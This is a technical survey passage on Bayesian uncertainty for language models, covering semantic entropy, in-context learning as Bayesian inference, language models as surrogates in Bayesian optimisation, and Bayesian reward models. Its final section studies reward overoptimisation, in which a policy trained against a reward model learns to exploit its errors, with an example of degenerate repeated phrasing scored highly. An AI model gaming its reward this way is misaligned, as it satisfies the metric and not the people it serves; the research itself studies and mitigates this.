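The largest models in these tests of Bayesian adapters have about 30 billion weights. All the methods need access to the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use them. The model's developer could, but research on open-weight models by groups at SRI International, Rutgers University and Trinity College Dublin does not show what frontier developers do internally.

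Anyone who can send a prompt can use the alternatives. Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and uses the share that agree as a measure of confidence. Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If six of ten answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten mean Canberra in different words, it is zero. Grouping by meaning removes the effect of differences in wording that make token probabilities hard to interpret.

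Recent results favour estimating a model's confidence by repeated sampling over asking the model to state it, at least for models without heavy post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that repeated sampling gave well-calibrated confidence for base models that answered directly, whereas the confidence that GPT-5.6 Sol stated in 2026 was well above its accuracy. These studies used different models and questions, so they don't compare the two methods directly.

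Samplawski and colleagues accept that output-based methods are often effective but correctly object that they cannot probe uncertainty in the weights. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the method further in 2024, intended it for arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next and did not expect it to catch consistent ones. But adapters sampled around the same base model can miss the Sydney error for much the same reason, because a posterior over the adapter has an advantage only for uncertainty that fine-tuning left unresolved.

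Nobody seems to know how large that advantage is in practice. Samplawski and colleagues note that the existing benchmark of uncertainty methods for language models, by Roman Vashurin and colleagues (2025), leaves out Bayesian methods, and none of their own nine methods uses only generated answers. One could also easily combine the two approaches by drawing ten answers from each sampled adapter, grouping them all by meaning, and subtracting the average entropy within each adapter from the entropy of the pool. The difference would measure how much the adapters disagree in their claims, regardless of wording.

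### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Their explanation is that the model has learned to infer a hidden concept behind each document, here a list of nationalities, and averages over the possibilities:

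p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Suppose a model initially gives the nationality list a probability of 1%, and each example is 20 times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives. After two examples the probability is 80%, and after three it is 99%. This posterior is over tasks, and the weights are still a point estimate.

Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions of such a predictor approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information about the concept. The condition is necessary because the examples have to outweigh the difference between prompts and pretraining text, since ordinary biographies rarely jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random text generator, and that the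 language model has learned this distribution perfectly. In their experiments on synthetic text, larger models learned better from prompts even when their pretraining loss was the same, which the theory does not explain.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test for real models. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor must have the martingale property:

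p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k

When a Bayesian model samples further data from its own predictions and updates on it, those predictions cannot change on average. For example, if a coin has landed heads in two of three tosses, a uniform prior gives a probability of 3/5 that the next toss is heads. Updating on a sampled head raises this probability to 4/6, and updating on a sampled tail lowers it to 3/6. The average is still 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

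The property would also provide epistemic uncertainty without access to the weights. If a Bayesian model simulates thousands of further tosses, the share of heads settles at a different value in each run, and the distribution of these values is the posterior. Its standard deviation is 0.2, but would be 0.03 after 200 heads in 300 real tosses.

Falck and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models sequences of coin tosses to continue, and tested whether the continuations were consistent with Bayesian inference. After 50 tosses, most models passed when they generated the next 25, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated the next 100. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also became certain more slowly than a Bayesian would as the data grew. They conclude that in-context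 learning is not Bayesian.

The conclusion is right for exact Bayesian inference, but language models could still be performing approximate inference. Falck and colleagues concentrated on short runs because, as they note, a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will have done so in 63% of runs by step 100. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model can fail the test and still make predictions close to a Bayesian's, so the size of the gap matters more than whether the model passes. The gap arises partly because language models take account of each token's position. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the effect of order by using permutations of the examples at prediction time, which takes more computation but no fine-tuning.

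Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. The probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting with five independently drawn answers removed most of the drift.

Stable beliefs were not always better. On CommonsenseQA, the model was 78% accurate when asked once and 50% accurate when it answered repeatedly without the starting answers. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78% and NLL fell from 3.04 to 0.88, but ECE rose from 10.7 to 19.7 points. Training the model to match its own later predictions reduced ECE to 6.7 points. Kim and colleagues stress that a model can be coherent without being calibrated or correct, and one that settles on a wrong answer, such as Sydney, still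 passes the coherence test perfectly.

### Sampling explanations

Inference can also run over pieces of text. Edward Hu and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for the reasoning that connects a question X to its answer Y. If Z is a possible chain of reasoning, the posterior is

p(Z | X, Y) ∝ p(X, Z, Y)

where the language model itself supplies the probability on the right. Nobody can add this up over all possible texts, so Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a GFlowNet objective, which trains it to produce each Z about as often as its posterior probability warrants. Ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to settle on one high-scoring explanation, whereas this method aims to keep all the plausible ones. They found that it could adapt a model to multi-step reasoning and tool use from few examples. The samples are readable, which no draw of adapter weights is.

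Yoshua Bengio, one of Hu's co-authors, and colleagues gave the idea a much larger role in their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI". One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The system would have no goals of its own, and its answers would remain uncertain where plausible theories disagreed. For the proposal to work, the system must be able to generate the true explanation, or something close to it, and assign it more than a negligible probability. If a language model supplies the theories, its pretraining determines which ones can meet those conditions.

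## Language models inside Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best of many options when testing each one takes a lot of time or money. For example, it can look for the molecule that fluoresces most strongly or the settings that make a neural network most accurate. It decides what to test next using uncertainty estimates from a model, so the search results are a practical check on those estimates. However, if the model already predicts roughly where the best options are, the search can succeed even when the uncertainty estimates are poor.

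### Choosing what to test

Bayesian optimisation starts with a few tested options. Researchers fit a fast model, called the surrogate, to the results so far, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every untested option. An acquisition function turns each prediction into a score. Researchers test the option with the highest score, add the result to the data, and repeat until the budget runs out. Active learning uses a similar loop, but its goal is to improve the model everywhere rather than to find the best option.

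A common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

score(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Suppose κ is 2, option A has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and option B has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A scores 5.4 and B scores 5.6, so the search tests B, which is probably worse but has a better chance of being outstanding. If the surrogate wrongly gives B a standard deviation of 0.1, B's score drops to 4.8 and the search tests A instead.

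Expected improvement measures how far an option is likely to exceed the best result so far, f*, counting anything below f* as zero:

EI(x) = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. If the best result so far is 5.2, the expected improvement is 0.017 for A and 0.028 for B, so B is again the better choice. If B's standard deviation were 0.1, its expected improvement would be practically zero.

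Thompson sampling draws one complete function from the surrogate's posterior and tests the option where that function is highest. The probability that it picks an option therefore equals the surrogate's probability that the option is the best. If the predictions for A and B are independent, it picks B 23% of the time with B's correct standard deviation and 4% of the time with the wrong one.

These rules depend mainly on how uncertainty differs between options. If every standard deviation is half what it should be, doubling κ fully corrects the problem. But if only B's standard deviation is too small, as in the example, no positive κ will put B ahead of A. Temperature scaling has the same limitation.

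The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how closely the values of two options should be related. After some tests with results y, measured relative to the prior mean, the prediction for a new option is

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here K holds the kernel values between the tested options, k those between the new option and the tested ones, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. If the prior variance is 1 and the only result so far is noiseless and 1 unit above the prior mean, an option with a correlation of 0.9 to the tested one has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. An option with a correlation of 0.2 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98. With κ = 2, the less correlated option scores higher, 2.16 against 1.77.

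All of this relies on the kernel measuring similarity sensibly. That is easy for a few numerical settings but much harder for molecules, where language models might help.

### Language models as surrogates for molecules

Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, tested whether language models help Bayesian optimisation find better molecules. Chemists estimate that at least 10¹⁰⁰ molecules are possible but have reported making only about 10⁸, so laboratories usually search a fixed list of molecules they can obtain. The study used six such lists of 392 to 10,449 molecules each. The goals were to minimise the redox potential or the solvation energy of battery electrolytes, to find drug candidates that bind well to a kinase, and to maximise the performance of laser materials, solar-cell materials and light-activated switches. Physics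 simulators supplied the results in place of laboratory measurements.

In the first set of experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues kept the language model's weights frozen. They gave the model each molecule as a SMILES string, a text notation in which sulfuric acid is OS(=O)(=O)O, and took the features from its last layer. They fed these features to a small neural network with three layers of 50 units and used the Laplace approximation to obtain its posterior. They chose the molecules by Thompson sampling.

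They compared three general-purpose models (T5-Base, GPT-2-Medium and Llama-2-7B) with T5-Chem, a version of T5 trained on chemistry. The two baselines without a language model were MolFormer, a transformer trained only on molecules, and Morgan fingerprints, here lists of 1,024 bits that record which small structures a molecule contains.

The general-purpose models, even Llama-2-7B, by far the largest model in the comparison, tended to do worse than the fingerprints. T5-Chem and MolFormer tended to do better than both the fingerprints and the general-purpose models. MolFormer was slightly ahead of T5-Chem on average, although it has 44 million weights to T5-Chem's 220 million. MolFormer was trained on 100 million molecules and T5-Chem on 33 million, so Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that chemical data matter more than language ability. T5-Chem did best overall on two further problems, each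 with two objectives.

The second set of experiments used Laplace-LoRA. After each test, Kristiadi and colleagues trained a new LoRA adapter on all the molecules tested so far and computed a Laplace posterior over the adapter and the output layer. Because the model here predicts a number instead of choosing an answer, the linearised posterior directly gives the mean and variance that an acquisition function needs. With both T5 and T5-Chem, fine-tuning improved the search on most problems compared with using frozen features, but it made T5-Chem's results worse on solar-cell materials. They attribute this to using the same training settings for every problem, as most users would.

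Processing the candidate molecules took more computation than training the adapter. A frozen model processes each molecule once, and its features can be stored. A fine-tuned model has to process the whole list of up to about 10,000 molecules again in every round and compute a Jacobian for each.

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that language models help with this kind of search only if they have been pretrained or fine-tuned on data from the domain, and preferably both. The experiments support this for their surrogates, but they do not show that the posterior over the adapter caused the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the features, and therefore the predicted means, as well as the uncertainty.

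### A search without a surrogate

In *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery*, Chen, Ramos and colleagues (2025) used the same six lists but reached a different view of general-purpose models. Their method, LLMAT, trains a classifier on the language model's features to separate promising molecules from the rest, and uses the classifier's odds as the acquisition function, without a surrogate.

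The classifier's loss makes this work. If u is the amount by which a tested molecule exceeds a threshold, or zero if it falls short, the molecule contributes

−u log π(x) − log(1 − π(x))

where π(x) is the classifier's output. For a single molecule this is lowest at π = u/(1 + u), where the odds π/(1 − π) equal u. A molecule that beats the threshold by 0.25 should get an output of 0.2, and so odds of 0.25. Across many molecules, the odds estimate the expected improvement without anyone having to fit a posterior.

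LLMAT also uses the classifiers to divide the list into more and less promising regions, then trains a new classifier within each. To choose between two halves of a region, it adds a bonus to the average result in each. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of molecules already tested in that half, so less-tested halves get a larger bonus. The method therefore still explores, but it measures uncertainty by counting tests rather than with a distribution over weights.

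LLMAT did better than Gaussian processes and the Laplace surrogates in searches of 100 rounds, averaged over all the lists and feature types. With frozen T5-Chem features, it even beat the Laplace surrogate with fine-tuning. Its best results on solvation energy, kinase inhibitors and light-activated switches used features from models with no special training in chemistry. Chen and colleagues argue that general-purpose models contain useful information about molecules, and that the design of the search determines how much of it can be used.

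They chose those best features for each list after seeing the results, which a chemist starting a new search could not do. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that general-purpose models are useless without domain data, and shows that a good search does not require a Bayesian surrogate. Dividing the list into regions accounted for only part of the success. With frozen features, a measure of performance over the whole search rose from 78.1 with one classifier for the entire list to 80.1 with three levels of division.

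### Surrogates that are only prompted

A simpler approach is to describe the problem to a chatbot, list the results so far, and ask it to predict the next one. The best-known method is LLAMBO, which Tennison Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024 for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. They used GPT-3.5 to suggest starting points from a description of the task, to propose new settings to try, and to act as the surrogate by predicting how well each would do. LLAMBO samples each prediction several times and uses the mean and variance of the answers. This variance comes from sampling the outputs of a model with a point estimate of its weights, so it does not reflect a posterior over weights.

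*Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.1 70B. The main tasks combined five public datasets with five types of machine-learning model, and each search started from five points and tested 25 more. LLAMBO was a weaker predictor than the conventional surrogates. A random forest made the most accurate predictions and a Gaussian process had the best calibrated uncertainty, while LLAMBO's intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. LLAMBO improved steadily as results accumulated.

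LLAMBO did much better at the start of a search. Starting points chosen from a description of the task gave better early results than random or evenly spread ones, and the fullest description worked best. When Rychert and colleagues removed the description and the names of the settings from the prompt, the predictions became less accurate and more overconfident, and accuracy fell most when there were few results to learn from. So LLAMBO benefits from what the model already knows about machine learning, but its uncertainty estimates are weak. The five datasets, which include Iris and Wine, are also standard teaching examples, so the model has probably read a lot about what works on them. Two smaller models, Gemma 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave unstable or unusable predictions.

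Kristiadi and colleagues made a similar comparison on 200 of the battery molecules, using an earlier prompting method called BO-LIFT. It was ineffective with Llama-2-7B and much better with GPT-4, where a search of 15 tests cost 12 to 18 dollars. A Bayesian surrogate using frozen features from T5-Chem did better still, and ran on consumer hardware.

The uncertainty of a prompted surrogate also depends on how the model is asked. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave language models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. For simple families of curves, they computed how much the curves that fit the points differed at each location, then checked whether the models were less certain where the curves differed more.

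With a neutral prompt the match was often weak, and sometimes the models were more certain where they should have been less certain. The match improved when the prompt included a warning that many functions could fit the points. An irrelevant warning about colour and smell in food descriptions hardly changed the predictions. The helpful warning worked much less well when Lei and Cooper asked for all the values in one reply instead of one at a time. In a single reply each value depends on the ones before it, which made the curves more coherent but made them fit the given points less closely.

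The models' confidence also fell at first and then recovered as points arrived one by one, even though each new point can only rule out curves. Showing a model the same points in a different order could change its predictions. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would give the same predictions in any order, because its posterior depends only on which points it has. In coin-toss experiments, Falck and colleagues likewise found that predictions from a prompt depart from exact Bayesian inference.

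Lei and Cooper then used the models in searches, measuring uncertainty by the probabilities of the generated digits. This measure is crude because a model can split its probability between "4.99" and "5.00", which suggests uncertainty even though the two values are almost the same. Even so, GPT-4o beat a Gaussian process on the Branin function, a textbook test problem that the prompt did not name. When Lei and Cooper moved the best points to unfamiliar places while keeping the function's general shape, the advantage disappeared. The success on the original version probably came from familiarity with the textbook function rather than a sound assessment of uncertainty.

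Results on more practical problems again depended on what information the model had. GPT-5.4 searched better than every conventional method on a battery-design task when the prompt named the variables and explained the goal. When tuning a decision-tree model on an unnamed dataset, a Qwen model made the fastest early progress, but a random-forest surrogate eventually found the best settings.

### Posteriors on top of the features

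Later work on weights has looked for uncertainty that is cheaper to compute than Laplace-LoRA's and easy to update after every test. Xiang, Xu and Lu (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization*, train an adapter as a point estimate and put a distribution only on the final layer, which combines the model's features φ(x) into a prediction:

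y = φ(x)ᵀβ + noise

The weights β have a Gaussian posterior with covariance S, and the variance of the prediction, excluding noise, is φᵀSφ. The ELBO has an exact formula for this simple layer, so training doesn't require sampling the weights. The method learns the adapter and the posterior together.

After a test, one can update the posterior without retraining:

S_new = S − (Sφ)(Sφ)ᵀ / (φᵀSφ + s²)

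If the variance at some option is 1 and the noise variance s² is 0.25, testing that option reduces its variance to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. The variance stays the same at options whose predictions were uncorrelated with this one's. Xiang and colleagues retrain the adapter only after a result to which the surrogate had given a low probability. Between retrainings, they can store and reuse the features of every molecule on a list. The full method combines several adapters of different ranks and gives more weight to those that explain the results better.

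With GPT-2 as the language model, the new method used 3.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.4 for a last-layer Laplace approximation and 16.8 for BLoB. On a pest-control problem with 25 choices of five options each, it reached a cost of about 12.6 in 20 steps, while the other two needed more than 40 to do about as well. All three used the same language model with LoRA, so this is some evidence that the kind of posterior matters. But the methods also train the adapter differently, and the new one pools several adapters, so their predicted means differ too, which could explain some of the gap.

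A small network with the same kind of last layer matched the language model's result on pest control using 0.7 gigabytes, but it took nearly 120 steps instead of 100. Replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama-3.1-8B brought only a marginal gain.

Bojana Ranković, Ryan-Rhys Griffiths and Philippe Schwaller take a related approach in *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2026). They put a Gaussian process on top of the language model's features and train the features to maximise the process's marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the results so far. This favours features that place options with similar results close together. If the features made every option look alike, the Gaussian process would expect them all to have the same value, and varied results would be very improbable. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*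 (2025), Menet, Terzić and colleagues note that features trained this way led to much better searches than fixed ones.

Both methods still treat the features as certain. If the language model gives two very different molecules nearly the same features, the layer on top will confidently predict similar values for them.

### Candidates written by the language model

A search can score every molecule in a list of 10,000, but it can't score all 20¹⁰⁰ possible proteins with 100 amino acids. Menet and colleagues instead have a language model generate the candidates. Thompson sampling tests each option with the probability that it is the best, so sampling from a model that generates each option with exactly that probability would be Thompson sampling.

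Their method, ToSFiT, fine-tunes the model towards this distribution by maximising

V(p) = Σ p(x) [μ(x) + √(−2 ln p(x)) σ(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the model generates x. The bracket is an upper confidence bound in which κ depends on how often the model already generates the candidate. For a candidate that it generates half the time, κ is 1.2, and for one that it generates 1% of the time, κ is 3.0. Training therefore favours candidates with high predicted values, and gives uncertain ones a larger bonus when they are rare.

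The mean and standard deviation here come from a Gaussian process, whose inputs are embeddings of the generated text or other measured features. The language model has no posterior over its weights. Menet and colleagues also set the Gaussian process's prior variance above the value that maximises the marginal likelihood. This is a common precaution against stopping the search too early, since uncertainty that is somewhat too wide can be safer than uncertainty that looks right on a few early results.

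They tested ToSFiT on answers to customer questions, heat-stable proteins and quantum circuits, using language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. With the same number of tests, it found better candidates than evolutionary search, reinforcement learning, prompting, and Thompson sampling from a fixed pool of 1,000 generated candidates. Their theory implies that the model should start close to good candidates and change slowly. In line with this, on the customer questions a high learning rate helped at first, but then the model lost what it had learned in pretraining and stopped improving.

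### Prior knowledge or good uncertainty

One can measure the value of prior knowledge by keeping the search method fixed and changing how much prior knowledge the language model can use. Moving the best points of the Branin function was one such test. Xiang and colleagues ran a more direct one by replacing the pretrained GPT-2 with one with random weights, which made the search for a low redox potential much less successful. ToSFiT also did significantly worse when Menet and colleagues left the number of qubits out of the prompt for quantum circuits. All three experiments show that prior knowledge can account for a large part of a language model's advantage.

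How one asks for this knowledge also matters. In *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs*, Karagözlü, Sonker and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of giving a Gaussian process a language model's knowledge about tuning a classifier. Asking the model to predict the result at every setting gave noisy values. Asking it several times where the best settings probably were gave a much better guide and a better search.

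They turn these guesses into a distribution π(x) over the location of the best option and multiply the acquisition function by π(x)^(β/t), where t is the number of tests so far. The prior therefore has less influence as results accumulate. With β = 3, a setting that the language model considers ten times as likely as another to be the best gets a tenfold advantage after three tests, but only a 1.26-fold advantage after thirty.

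Karagözlü and colleagues also separated the effect of the language model's initial knowledge from that of learning during the search. On four neural-network tuning tasks, one version kept the model's first guess throughout, while another asked for a new guess after every test and showed the model extra measurements such as training losses. The updated guesses led to better searches. This comparison is useful because Rushil Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that some language-model agents hardly respond to their test results. Such an agent can look like a good optimiser while relying entirely on its initial knowledge.

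*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative comparison of prior knowledge with a conventional surrogate. Its agent, Sara, is a language model that can consult a Gaussian process before choosing each test. The paper compares Sara with Ax, a standard optimiser that uses a Gaussian process but cannot read a description of the problem, and with a version of LLAMBO that reads the description but has no Gaussian process. Both language-model methods used Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the median gap between the best result found and the best possible one, so lower is better. Units differ between problems.

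| Problem | Description given | Evenly spread tests | Ax | LLAMBO | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann function, 6 inputs | No | 1.22 | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.011 |
| Ackley function, 10 inputs | No | 19.3 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 4.0 |
| Suzuki reaction | Yes | 64.2 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 0.5 |
| Heck reaction | Yes | 64.3 | 2.3 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig reaction | Yes | 80.7 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 |
| Grignard reaction | Yes | 75.8 | 7.0 | 36.6 | 1.8 |
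| Network tuning, Airlines | Yes | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Network tuning, Dionis | Yes | 12.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Without a description, LLAMBO was little better than spreading the tests evenly, and Sara only matched Ax. On the reactions, LLAMBO started well but stalled far from the best yield. Ax started slowly but came close to it. Sara started and finished well. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld the description, Sara progressed at about the same rate as Ax. The description therefore gave the search its fast start, and the Gaussian process did most of the later refinement. On the Airlines task, prior knowledge alone was enough.

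The reactions are artificial functions modelled on real chemistry, so the language model's textbook knowledge may fit them better than it would fit a new laboratory problem. Contamination also complicated the test of Sara's Gaussian process. When Brunzema and colleagues removed it, the agent sometimes recognised the standard test functions from the results alone, even though the inputs had been renamed and the best points shifted. They therefore added random functions that the agent could not have memorised. The Gaussian process was clearly useful on those with 12 or 16 inputs, but they were drawn from a Gaussian process, which is the most favourable case for that surrogate.

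Removing a Gaussian process takes away its predicted means as well as its uncertainty, so even this experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the uncertainty. Testing that requires keeping the means and changing only the standard deviations. Menet and colleagues came closest to doing this. One of their reinforcement-learning baselines used the same language model and the same kind of Gaussian process as ToSFiT but maximised only the predicted mean. Another added a general reward for variety, regardless of which candidates were uncertain. ToSFiT beat both, which is good evidence that knowing which candidates are uncertain improves a search.

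That uncertainty came from a Gaussian process, though, and a posterior over a language model's weights has yet to pass an equally direct test. One could test Kristiadi and colleagues' fine-tuned surrogates by keeping each molecule's predicted value, shuffling the Laplace variances among the molecules, and rerunning the search. If the search did just as well with shuffled variances, the posterior would have contributed only random exploration.

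## Bayesian reward models

A reward model takes the place of human judges when a chatbot is trained. It usually stays fixed while the chatbot learns to score well on it, so any kind of response that it overrates becomes more common. In Bayesian optimisation, such errors do less damage because testing an overrated candidate gives a poor result, which corrects the surrogate. A posterior over the reward model's weights could help chatbot training by identifying the least reliable scores. Training can then penalise responses whose scores are uncertain, whereas in Bayesian optimisation uncertainty is a reason to test a candidate.

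### Scores from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, relates these choices to scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

The reward r(x, y) is a single number that a language model outputs for prompt x and response y. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning a comparison, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices.

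The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant, such as 10, to the reward of every response to one prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine that constant.

Developers then use the reward model to improve a chatbot, which researchers in this field call the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises

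average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the chatbot before this training, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

### Best-of-n sampling and overoptimisation

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, needs no further training of the policy. Its KL divergence has a simple formula. Give each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's responses that score lower. Keeping the best of n makes a response of rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

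KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 8.4 nats for n = 12,500. Its derivation assumes that no two responses tie. Ahmad Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that the formula is, in general, an upper bound.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this selection gets stronger. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each one and scored the results with the gold model.

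The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is reward overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b × d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. They chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. It puts the peak at d = a/(2b) and the complete loss of the gain at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 responses, the gain would disappear only at 16 nats, or about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly gentle test. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, although Gao and colleagues warn that equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation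 across the two methods.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance. Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

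### Why the highest score favours errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 1,000 responses then has an average score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. Errors average zero over all the responses, but selection picks out the ones that are large and positive. Gao and colleagues give the general formula. With both means at zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

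s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If every response has the same error variance, this only shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The highest-scoring response is still the best choice, and quality keeps rising with n. Quality can fall only if something else goes wrong, such as errors being much larger for some responses than for others.

For example, suppose the error variance is 0.25 for 99% of responses and 100 for the other 1%. The top-scoring of ten responses has an average quality of about 1.3, because a set of ten rarely includes a response with the larger error variance. A set of 1,000 includes about ten of them, and one usually gets the top score, so the average quality of the top-scoring response drops to about 0.2. If the error variances were known, shrinking each score according to its error variance before choosing from the 1,000 would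 raise the average quality to 2.9.

The shrunken score is a posterior mean. If a reward model's output were the correct posterior mean of the true reward, any policy's expected true reward would equal its expected score, and overoptimisation could not occur. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this equality in a proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Bayesian inference therefore does not by itself require a penalty for uncertainty. A penalty makes sense if the developer wants to avoid risk or needs to adjust scores that are not correct posterior means.

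### A Laplace posterior over the reward model

Laplace-LoRA provides a variance for each score. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model with an ordinary adapter and then apply the Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights. A comparison is a classification with two options, so the method carries over directly. Each reward becomes a Gaussian whose mean is the trained model's score r and whose variance is Λ. They then select responses by one of two penalised scores:

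r − k√Λ or r − kΛ

The first subtracts k standard deviations and the second k variances. (The paper's subscripts for the two are swapped.) With k = 1, the two penalties can lead to opposite choices:

| Response | Reward | Variance | Reward minus one standard deviation | Reward minus one variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The ranking under the variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were a third as large, A and B would have rewards of 2 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.11. Their penalised rewards would then be 1 and 0.89, so A would rank higher. Under the standard-deviation penalty, A ranks higher on either scale.

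The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model was a reward model with 7 billion weights, trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion weights, and the Bayesian reward model had 70 million. Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

With the ordinary reward model, the gold score fell at large n. Both penalties reduced this overoptimisation, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. An ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. The penalty grew with n, so the variance was larger for extreme responses, where the penalty is most needed.

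If the posterior were right, subtracting a penalty from its mean could only lower the expected gold score. The penalty helped, which is evidence that the posterior's mean is too high for extreme responses, even though its variance correctly indicates which ones to distrust.

According to the paper's conclusion, the method also works in RLHF, but the results section covers only best-of-n. The only reinforcement-learning run the paper describes uses an ordinary reward model and illustrates overoptimisation. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the overoptimised policy repeated phrases such as "quality and quality and ensure compliance". The reward model scored this response 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

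The results cover a range of values of k, but a developer without a gold model would need another way to choose k. Laplace-LoRA also requires a gradient calculation for every prediction, which here meant 12.5 million gradients and would take far more computation with billions of weights.

### The variance of a single score

The penalties use the variance of one reward, while the training data are informative only about differences. In the curvature that the Laplace approximation uses, each comparison contributes

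p(1 − p) × [∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)] [∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)]ᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that y₁ wins and ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. If a change in the weights raises both rewards equally for every training pair, it adds no curvature, and the posterior keeps the prior's full variance in that direction. Part of Λ may therefore reflect the prior's width rather than any doubt about which response is better.

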